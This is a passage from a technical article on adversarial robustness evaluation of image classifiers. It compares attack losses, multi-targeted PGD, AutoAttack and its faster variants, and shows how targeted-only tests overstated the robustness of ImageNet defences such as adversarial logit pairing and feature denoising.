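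They then counted such cases on one adversarially trained network. PGD failed on 190 pictures for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. PGD's failed versions of these pictures had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the other attack's successful versions, so PGD had optimised its loss better and still missed the adversarial examples.

Their attack, sequential difference maximisation (SDM), works in stages. The first lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage n uses a ratio that, while the attack is failing, comes to

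(p(m) − p(y)) / (p(m) − p[n])

where m is the top rival and p[n] is the nth-highest probability, plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. For n = 3, the example gives −0.73/0.072, or about −10. This resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits: the attacker can raise it by closing the gap to the true class or by pushing the nth class down. Like the probability margin, it remains exposed to underflow.

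With a budget of 8/255 and 500 total steps per attack, SDM had a success rate of 58.79% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. Since SDM changes both the loss and the order in which the attack optimizes its objectives, these figures don't show how much the new ratio contributes. With budgets of 16/255 and above, Auto-PGD did slightly better than SDM on the same network.

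## Why do untargeted evaluations contain targeted attacks?

An evaluator with an untargeted goal can run one targeted attack for each wrong class and count the picture as broken if any of them causes any error. This makes the attack loss targeted but leaves the goal untargeted. AutoAttack, the standard suite, makes up to twenty runs on each picture, eighteen of which are targeted.

### One rival per run

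The margin loss is the largest of K − 1 differences, one for each wrong class t. The evaluator wants its highest value over all permitted changes δ, and the order of two maxima makes no difference:

max over δ of { max over t ≠ y of [z(t) − z(y)] } = max over t ≠ y of { max over δ of [z(t) − z(y)] }

The left side describes one attack on the margin loss, which at each step targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest. The right side describes K − 1 separate attacks, each of which targets the same wrong class throughout. A perfect search would give the same answer either way, but PGD can miss the maximum, and a single difference is often easier to maximize than the largest of several.

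Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, K − 1 targeted PGD runs, one per wrong class, always find a misclassified input if the allowed perturbations contain one. Each run maximizes z(t) − z(y) for one wrong class t. This difference has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD reaches its maximum over the allowed perturbations from any starting point. With the margin loss or cross-entropy, the result depends on where PGD starts.

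Running one targeted attack per wrong class also finds the error in both of the earlier small examples. Cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and MIFPE each missed at least one of these errors when the attack started from the unaltered image.

Real networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. They expect separate runs to help most when the network behaves almost linearly within the budget, as adversarially trained networks tend to. Their measurements agree, with the same total number of steps for both methods:

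| Network | Ordinary PGD, tuned | One target per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| A second CIFAR-10 network, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The differences are small partly because ordinary PGD had 180 random starts on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on MNIST, with 1,000 steps from each. On CIFAR-10, adding more starts to ordinary PGD barely helped, which suggests that few starting points lead to the remaining errors. The MNIST network is far from linear around its test images, and the number of starts mattered more there than the loss did.

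### The procedure and its cost

For a picture with true label y, the multi-targeted attack works as follows:

1. List the K − 1 wrong classes, usually with the likeliest first.
2. Take the next class t, choose a random starting point within the budget, and run PGD on z(t) − z(y).
3. Check the label after every step. If it is anything other than y, record the picture as broken and stop, even if the label is not t.
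4. If the run ends without an error, go back to step 2 with the next class.
5. Count the picture as robust only if every run has failed.

The difference z(t) − z(y) suits this purpose better than targeted cross-entropy, because it does not push the other wrong classes down.

A picture that resists every targeted attack needs all K − 1 runs, which means 9 on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, that is 99,900 steps for one ImageNet picture. The usual shortcut is to target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered picture. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting just the top two was enough to beat ordinary PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 networks with equal computation.

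This shortcut gives up the guarantee. If the only reachable class ranks fiftieth, attacks that target only the top nine may miss it, and the evaluator will record a vulnerable image as robust.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) calculates the amounts of computation given below, counting each forward run of the network and each gradient computation as one pass.

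| Attack | Runs on each picture | Passes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 untargeted run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 2,727 |
| Square | 1 untargeted run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

**Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** is the cheapest part, and it pushes towards all the wrong classes at once.

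Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, the scale-free version of the margin, targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein compared it with an untargeted DLR attack from five random starts. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 percentage points, but the untargeted attack did better on six of nine MNIST models. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack because it had 900 steps against 500. However, Gowal and colleagues also found an advantage for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with equal steps.

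**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest change to the input that causes an error, and the evaluator then checks whether that change fits within the budget. At each step, it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted version avoids this by using only the boundary between the true class and the target.

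**Square** is a black-box attack that tries random changes, mostly to square patches of the image, and keeps those that improve its loss. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients.

Both Auto-PGD attacks adjust their step size automatically. The first step is 2ε, long enough to move a colour value across its whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not increased since. After halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The early, long steps explore the allowed region, and the later, shorter ones refine the result. Each move after the first also includes a quarter of the previous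 move, to smooth the path. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

### The worst case for each picture

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if at least one of the four attacks breaks it. The combined accuracy can therefore be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks may break different pictures. Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks show how much this matters:

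| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| One trained on a loss other than softmax cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy, and combining all four attacks breaks only 24 more of the 10,000 pictures than targeted DLR alone. On the second, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy for a network with no robustness. On k-Winners-Take-All, which was built to destroy gradients, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the network's clean accuracy, so it broke nothing. Square broke the most pictures, but the other attacks broke almost 200 that it missed.

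Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack in the suite. Over 49 deterministic models, it was always less than 12 points behind the best individual attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70, and FAB up to 59. The whole suite gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported on 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points on 13 of them. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that needed much more computation.

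### Choosing fewer or better targets

The full suite can take 9,727 passes on an image that withstands every attack, just over half of them for Square. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the suite skips the later ones, so the most robust models take longest to test. Running time matters for large tests, such as the one Xie and colleagues ran on a million images, and for developers who want to check a network repeatedly during training.

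*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the *minimum-margin attack*, which saves time by targeting only the three most likely wrong classes and stopping at the first success. It uses z(t) − z(y) as its loss, with Auto-PGD's step-size rule and 20 steps per target. On CIFAR-10, targeting three classes kept 99.13% of the successes of the same attack on every wrong class, in about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, it kept 99.49% in 3% of the time, because it skipped 96 of the 99 wrong classes.

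Gao and colleagues use the name AutoAttack for a version with untargeted DLR and FAB, and test the targeted version separately. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51.14% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD, 46.43% under the untargeted suite and 46.12% under the targeted suite. The minimum-margin attack with three targets left 46.69%, within 0.6 points of the targeted suite, and took about 2% as long to run. With nine targets and 100 steps each, the minimum-margin attack matched the targeted suite's 46.12%.

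Gao and colleagues also found that the plain difference between two logits worked better than the targeted DLR loss that AutoAttack uses. In a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, the logit difference succeeded on 5,219 images and targeted DLR on 5,078. DLR succeeded on only two images where the logit difference failed. The test covered one network and a short attack, but it suggests that DLR's rescaling doesn't always help when the logits are already of an ordinary size.

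Melamed and colleagues improve the choice of targets instead of reducing their number. Their method, MALT, divides each wrong class's gap to the true class by the rate at which a change to the picture can close that gap:

estimated distance to class t = [z(y) − z(t)] / ‖∇ₓ[z(t) − z(y)]‖

In the earlier panda example, bear had a lower logit than gibbon but took a smaller budget to reach. An attack that follows this rule tries bear first, while one that ranks classes by logit tries gibbon first.

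For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact Euclidean distance. The exact distance under the maximum norm requires dividing by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead, because every colour value can change by the full budget. A network's gradient also changes as the input changes, so the score only estimates the order.

MALT scores the 100 most likely classes and runs Auto-PGD on the nine with the best scores, which takes 1,900 passes in total. In two ImageNet examples, it found errors by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, neither of which AutoAttack targeted. But such pictures are rare. On five ImageNet models, MALT caused errors on between one and three more of the 5,000 test pictures than AutoAttack. On four CIFAR-100 models, the gain was at most 7 in 10,000. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave the same accuracy on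 the one model tested.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, attacks that target only the nine most likely classes miss very few adversarial examples. MALT's main benefit is that it runs about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100.

### A single run that comes close

Another way to save time is to strengthen the untargeted run itself. *Alternating Objectives* switched losses partway through a single PGD run. Switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on average compared with using one loss throughout. Xie and colleagues' probability margin loss mixes two losses at every step. Its gradient is p(y) times the untargeted cross-entropy gradient plus p(m) times the targeted cross-entropy gradient for the top rival m, so the targeted part gains weight as m becomes more probable.

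In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, reported a hybrid that nearly matches the targeted attack. It uses cross-entropy for Auto-PGD's initialisation and untargeted DLR for the main loop. They tested it on a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, with a clean accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

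| Version of Auto-PGD | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR start, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| Untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| The same, with extra start-up steps | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The best hybrid took a seventh of the targeted attack's time and left accuracy 0.15 percentage points higher, a difference of 15 images in 10,000. On all twelve networks in the study, the attacks ranked in the same order from weakest to strongest: untargeted DLR, hybrid, improved hybrid and targeted.

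Initialisation here means computing the gradient once before the main loop, so cross-entropy determines little more than the first step. That step can still matter a great deal because it is 2ε long, which moves nearly every colour value to the top or bottom of its allowed range, and the later steps start from there.

The improved version adds a few steps at the start of the main loop. For each picture, it takes the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class, and maximises the *negative* of the targeted DLR for that class. While the model is still correct, this amounts to raising

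[z(y) − z(t)] / (z(y) − [s(3) + s(4)]/2)

where s(3) and s(4) are the third- and fourth-highest logits. The numerator grows when the tenth class falls. The denominator shrinks when the third and fourth classes rise. Lowering the true class also raises the ratio, because it shrinks the denominator by a larger proportion than the numerator. The extra steps therefore weaken the true class and bring up rivals that the margin loss would ignore. They end when the attack detects the first large jump in the share of pictures whose tenth class stays the same from one step to the next.

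Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is better for initialisation and DLR for the main loop. The conclusion about the main loop is well supported, but the one about initialisation is less clear, because starting with DLR also improved the cross-entropy attack, from 70.28% to 69.55%. The benefit may come from changing the loss, whichever loss comes first.

Small differences in these results also call for caution. Running untargeted cross-entropy together with the targeted attack left 67.31%, slightly more than the 67.29% left by the targeted attack alone. A combination can't do worse than one of its members, so the targeted attack must have given slightly different results in the two runs. Adding the best hybrid to the targeted attack gave 67.25%, so the hybrid would improve a full suite very little and is useful mainly as a substitute that takes less compute.

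### What a fixed suite cannot settle

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

A fixed suite of attacks suits variants of adversarial training particularly well. Carlini and colleagues included only a few of the dozens of such variants in AutoAdvExBench, because they differ in how developers train them but hardly at all in how one attacks them. A defence that changes how the network computes or outputs its answer may need a different attack, and a fixed suite has no step for finding out why an attack failed.

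The suite's developers had to adapt it for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, replaced targeted DLR with the untargeted version, and evaluated each change in Square by its average effect over 20 runs of the network. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can restore the correct label.

Averaging may not be enough either. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that applies random preprocessing to each picture. A plot showed that the loss around a picture was full of spikes, where a gradient search gets stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother but left a significant local optimum. The paper concludes that plain gradient descent on the full defence was very unlikely to find adversarial examples, and that this simple plot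 would have been strong evidence that the original results were unreliable.

The clearest recent case involves defences with *dummy classes*. These defences give the network an extra output class for each real one, and count a prediction of the dummy as a prediction of its real class. An attack can then improve its loss by lowering the true class's score and moving the image into that class's dummy, but this gets it no closer to an error because the defence still counts the prediction as correct.

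One such defence, DUCAT combined with adversarial training, kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reduced this to 32.01% with a 100-step attack designed for dummy classes, and to 29.52% with a 1,000-step version. The 100-step attack used less than 2% as many steps as AutoAttack. AutoAttack's losses were wrong for this defence, so running it for longer would probably not have lowered accuracy as far.

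## How did targeted-only tests mislead comparisons on ImageNet?

A targeted loss does no harm in an untargeted evaluation if the evaluator counts every error. But two prominent ImageNet defences from 2018, adversarial logit pairing and feature denoising, were originally tested only with targeted white-box attacks. Both seemed far more robust than they were against an attacker who would accept any error, though for different reasons.

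### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues published adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in March 2018. They first brought the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet, using a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures. They then added a term that penalises the network when a picture x and its adversarial version x̃ have different logits:

training loss = cross-entropy on both pictures + λ × ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖²

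The constant λ sets the weight of the pairing term. Suppose a clean picture has logits (4, 2, 1), where class 1 is the true class, and its adversarial version has (2.5, 2.4, 1). The two cross-entropies are 0.17 and 0.76. The squared difference between the logits is 1.5² + 0.4², or 2.41, so with λ = 0.5 the pairing term adds 1.2, more than both cross-entropies together. The network already labels the adversarial picture correctly, but training still pushes the two sets of logits closer together.

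The pairing term is small whenever the attack used in training fails to move the logits. This happens if the logits are stable, but also if the attack misses perturbations that would move them a long way.

Kannan and colleagues used the dog-breed argument to justify training and testing their ImageNet models with targeted attacks only. They cited Athalye and colleagues for the argument, but may not have seen the warning that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. That warning is in the conference version of Athalye and colleagues' paper, from July 2018, four months after Kannan and colleagues published.

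They ran eight kinds of attack, half with random targets and half with the least likely class as the target. The budget was at most 16/255, and no attack took more than 10 steps. These were the lowest accuracies they found for Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network:

| Training | Accuracy under targeted attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| An earlier form of adversarial training | 1.5% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 3.9% |
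| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

The abstract compares the 27.9% with the 1.5%, but the 3.9% is the better baseline because it comes from Kannan and colleagues' own implementation of adversarial training. Even that baseline was weak. Later in 2018, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101, another standard network, on adversarial images alone, without logit pairing. It kept 49.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD with random targets at 16/255, whereas Kannan and colleagues' ResNet-101 had kept 30.2% with logit pairing. The two tests differed in some details, but the gap suggests that how a team carried out adversarial training mattered more than the pairing term.

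Ten steps are also very few for this budget. Kannan and colleagues used steps of at most 2/255, so one run could move a colour value by at most 20/255, while the allowed range is 32/255 wide. From a random start, about three in eight values begin more than 20/255 from the end of the range that the attack pushes them towards, so they can't reach it even if every step goes in that direction.

### Running the attack for longer

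In July 2018, Engstrom and colleagues tested an ALP model released by Kannan and colleagues. Using the developers' evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps at 16/255. With random targets, the attack had a 98.6% success rate and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

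In plots of the loss around individual images, the surface was sometimes bumpier for the model trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) than for an ordinary network. The attack also needed more steps to succeed against the ALP model, but at the full budget both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures are not directly comparable. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the 0.6% result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. According to Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, the model that Engstrom and colleagues tested was trained on clean images with the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with mixed adversarial training. The clean accuracies also differ. Kannan and colleagues reported about 72% for their models,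 while Dong and colleagues measured 49.0% for the publicly available ALP model in their benchmark.

Mosbach and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by attacking another model from Kannan and colleagues, one fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the data set with 200 classes. With random targets and a budget of 16/255, the model's accuracy was 31.8% under 10 steps of PGD and 10.0% under 400 larger steps. When they ran the longer attack from 100 random starts and kept the most harmful result for each picture, accuracy fell to 3.6%. The network, goal and budget stayed the same, so only the more thorough search can explain the fall.

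The targeted attack broke ALP once it ran for long enough, and counting any misclassification as a success lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point. The targeted goal therefore does not explain why ALP collapsed.

### The cheaper methods

An untargeted test with the same short attacks could have misled too. Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need no adversarial examples during training. *Clean logit pairing* penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean pictures, and *logit squeezing* penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues released no models for either method, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 16/255:

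| Training | Data | One short run | One long run | Many long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Mixed adversarial training | MNIST | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| The same with ALP | MNIST | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

The short run had 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The long runs had larger steps, 200 on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the worst result for each image over 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Although the attack was untargeted throughout, logit squeezing on MNIST lost over 65 points between the first column and the last, while adversarial training lost about 7.

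A gradient-free attack left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, well below the 70.6% under the short gradient attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. But the thorough gradient attack left only 5.0%, so the gradient-free attack could raise suspicion without showing how bad the problem was.

ALP did better in these tests than the methods that need less computation, at least when combined with adversarial training. When half of the training pictures were adversarial, adding the pairing term raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When all were adversarial, the changes were −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Each test used 1,000 pictures, so the smaller differences could be chance. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains reflect real robustness or a loss surface that is harder to search.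 The gains are much smaller than the 24 points in the original ImageNet comparison.

### Training against the wrong goal

The targeted goal did cause two other problems. It made the original claim weaker, and it changed what the network learned to resist.

Kannan and colleagues trained against an attack that lowered the loss on one chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss on the true class. If the chosen class is the least likely one, training never includes attacks aimed at the classes most easily confused with the true one, and if it is chosen at random, training rarely includes them. With random targets, a given wrong class has about a 10% chance of ever being the target for a given picture over 110 passes through ImageNet, the length of Xie and colleagues' training.

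Engstrom and colleagues criticised this choice, and Mosbach and colleagues tested it on Tiny ImageNet. They trained four pairs of networks. The only difference within each pair was whether the training attacks were untargeted or aimed at the least likely class. In three of the four pairs, the network trained on untargeted attacks was more robust to both random and least likely targets. For example, it kept 17.9% accuracy under random targets, compared with 9.4% for the other network, when half the training images were adversarial and neither network used logit pairing.

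Mosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of the criticism, but the fourth pair of networks, trained only on adversarial pictures, showed the opposite. The untargeted version had 12.5% accuracy under attack, and the least-likely version had 16.3%. The untargeted version also classified only 19.6% of clean pictures correctly, so it had barely learned the task. An untargeted attack with a budget as large as 16/255 may be too strong to train against without including some clean pictures.

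### How targets can reverse a ranking

A targeted test can rank two defences in the wrong order even if every attack is perfect. Suppose a task has 10 classes, and an attacker can make defence A predict exactly one of the nine wrong classes for each picture. Against defence B, the attacker can produce any of the nine wrong classes on 30% of the pictures and none on the rest. If the target is a wrong class chosen at random, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time against A and 30% against B, so A appears more robust. An untargeted attack succeeds on every picture against A but still only 30% against B.

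| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with random targets | 11% | 30% |
| Untargeted robust accuracy | 0% | 70% |

A random-target attack succeeds against A only when it draws the one reachable class out of nine, which happens 11% of the time. Against B it succeeds on the 30% of pictures that are vulnerable, because any target works on those. The random-target test therefore makes A look almost three times as hard to attack as B, although an untargeted attack succeeds on every picture against A and on only 30% against B.

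The result also depends on how the target is chosen. If A's reachable class is always the most likely wrong class, attacks that target that class always succeed against A, and attacks that target the least likely class never do. B scores 30% in both cases.

The example sits at the two ends of a general range. Let S be the success rate of a perfect attack with random targets, averaged over the possible draws, and let U be the share of pictures on which the attacker can cause any error. With K classes, each vulnerable picture has between 1 and K − 1 reachable wrong classes, so it contributes between 1/(K − 1) and 1 to the count of targeted successes. This gives

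S ≤ U ≤ (K − 1) × S

Defence A is at the upper end, since 9 × 11.1% is 100%, and defence B is at the lower end. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so the upper limit on U reaches 100% when S is about 0.1%, and it is uninformative for any larger S. A random-target success rate of 0.4% is therefore compatible with an untargeted robust accuracy of anything from 0% to 99.6%.

Mosbach and colleagues' results contain a real reversal, this time between two kinds of target. The figures are accuracies on Tiny ImageNet after 400-step attacks from 100 random starts:

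| Training | Random targets | Least likely targets |
|---|---|---|
| Half clean pictures, half untargeted attacks | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Only attacks on the least likely class | 16.3% | 21.8% |

Under random targets, the network trained on untargeted attacks is ahead by 16 pictures in 1,000, which could be chance. Under least likely targets, it is behind by 63 in 1,000, as expected, because the other network was trained against that kind of attack. Each figure is an upper bound on untargeted robust accuracy, which is therefore at most 15.5% for one network and 16.3% for the other. These bounds don't show which network is more robust.

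### Feature denoising

Xie and colleagues developed the next leading ImageNet defence, feature denoising, and were much more careful about optimisation. They added blocks to a ResNet-152 to smooth its intermediate results, for example by averaging each position with similar ones elsewhere in the image. They then trained the network on 30-step targeted attacks at 16/255.

They tested it with random targets at the same budget, following what they called common protocols. Accuracy was 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, 45.5% under 100 and 42.6% under 2,000. The same network without the denoising blocks had 52.5% under 10 steps and 39.2% under 2,000. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running the attack for longer would probably not have changed much, unlike in the ALP tests. The abstract gives the 42.6% without saying that the attacks were targeted.

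A year later, Qin and colleagues attacked the published networks with both goals, as well as networks they had trained themselves. They used the first 1,000 pictures of the test set, and the attack loss was always a difference between two logits:

| Network | Budget | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 38.9% | 0.4% |
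| Local linearization | 4/255 | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearization | 16/255 | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 16/255, the feature-denoising network resisted attacks toward a random target class on 62% of the images, but its accuracy was only 7.5% when any misclassification counted as a successful attack. The attack's goal accounts for most of this difference, whereas for ALP it was the attack's search. Training on targeted attacks can't fully explain the low accuracy, because local linearization, Qin and colleagues' own method, doesn't train on them and did no better at 16/255.

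The advantage of feature denoising over plain adversarial training also shrinks, from 3.4 points in Xie and colleagues' longest targeted test to 1.2 points, or 12 pictures in 1,000, in the untargeted one. Qin and colleagues trained their own versions of both at 4/255, and feature denoising was ahead by one picture under random targets and behind by eight under the untargeted attack. None of these differences is large enough to rank the two methods. However, Dong and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on eight ImageNet models, including ALP, and found feature denoising the most robust to white-box attacks, though their set did not include plain PGD adversarial training.

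Local linearization ties with feature denoising under random targets at 4/255, with four successful attacks on each, but leads by 8.1 points under the untargeted attack. An evaluator who had only the random-target results would have missed local linearization's main advantage.

Even the accuracies measured with untargeted attacks are probably somewhat too high. Qin and colleagues also used a multi-targeted attack, but they didn't run it on ImageNet because it could have taken several days on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy 0.9 to 5.5 points lower than their untargeted attack did.

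### From 16/255 to 4/255

Qin and colleagues' table suggests why targeted tests appealed to researchers who used a budget of 16/255. At that budget, the untargeted attack leaves all three networks with between 6% and 8% accuracy, so their results barely differ, while the random-target success rates span almost 6 points. At 4/255, the untargeted attack distinguishes the networks, and the random-target attack almost never succeeds.

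If every network fails at 16/255, an evaluator can either make the attacker's goal harder or reduce the budget. Reducing the budget is better for a general robustness claim because the evaluator can still count every error. Another problem with the larger budget is that the original label may no longer be the only correct one. Qin and colleagues found that images attacked at 16/255 seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes.

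ImageNet comparisons now mostly use the untargeted goal with a budget of 4/255 in the maximum norm. RobustBench ranks its ImageNet models this way, by accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel gives averages for the 30 models in this ranking of 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Other researchers use the ranking to choose their models. For a study of whether robust networks categorise pictures as people do, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took two of their four main networks and all 17 additional ones from RobustBench. They list these accuracies for the main four, all on the same 1,000 pictures at 4/255:

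| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD gives figures 1.6 to 4.3 points higher than AutoAttack, but both put the networks in the same order.

Older ImageNet results are easy to misread next to these. The ResNet-101 here has 42.2% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues reported for feature denoising in 2018, but the older test allowed changes four times as large and used only attacks aimed at a random class. The closest match in Qin and colleagues' results is 38.9%, the accuracy of their own version of feature denoising under an untargeted attack at 4/255. Swin-L is more than 23 points higher, although the two tests used different attacks and different samples of 1,000 images.

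## How far can the attack loss change a ranking of defences?

Using random targets changed the ranking of defences on ImageNet because it changed the attacker's goal. The choice of attack loss can also change the ranking, even if every attack is untargeted and has the same budget.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that an attack overstates the robust accuracy of defence A by e(A) points and that of defence B by e(B). Neither number can be negative, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The measured gap is

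measured(A) − measured(B) = [true(A) − true(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

If the attack overstates every defence's robust accuracy by 3 points, the errors cancel when the defences are compared, and the ranking is still correct. If it overstates A by 8 points and B by 1, A ranks ahead of B even when it is actually 6 points worse.

The errors don't have to be equal if they are small. If every error is between 0 and 3 points, any two defences with a measured gap of more than 3 points are ranked in the right order. How much the loss can change a ranking therefore depends on how much the error varies between defences.

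### One attack with different losses

Yu and colleagues ran the same 100-step PGD with several losses on 15 CIFAR-10 networks, keeping the step sizes, momentum and random seed fixed. They also reported reference figures from RobustBench, most of which come from AutoAttack. The table below gives the accuracy of five of these networks under each attack. The MIFPE column uses the version with the recalculated factor t*.

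| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Reference, as printed | Reference, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Level Sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% | 40.22% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% | 41.44% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% | 44.83% |
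| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% | 43.21% |

Neural Level Sets ranks first of 15 networks when the attack uses cross-entropy, 11 points ahead of the next, but last when the attack uses the margin loss. The cross-entropy gradient underflows because this network's logits are very large, so the error hardly affects the other networks.

MMA training tries to increase the distance from each training picture to the nearest error. It ranks ahead of YOPO and fast adversarial training under cross-entropy and every other loss in the table, but behind both in the reference figures. Those two methods were designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. To correct the ranking, the attack needs a set of targets. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on an MMA network with untargeted DLR from five random starts and measured 50.26% accuracy. With targeted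 DLR and nine targets, they measured 41.74%.

On the other 13 networks, cross-entropy overstates robust accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points but gives the same order as the reference figures. The margin loss also gives that order. DLR reverses one pair of networks, which are 0.07 points apart under DLR and 0.51 points apart in the reference figures. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, then, the choice of loss has a large effect on the accuracy that a paper reports but very little effect on the ranking.

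No simple loss is best against every defence. Against YOPO, cross-entropy reduced accuracy by 1.0 points more than the margin loss and 1.5 points more than DLR. MIFPE with t* beat cross-entropy on all 15 networks, but GAMA-PGD, an attack from 2020, slightly beat MIFPE on both of the study's ImageNet networks. GAMA-PGD was weaker than even cross-entropy against Neural Level Sets, where it left 79.69% accuracy.

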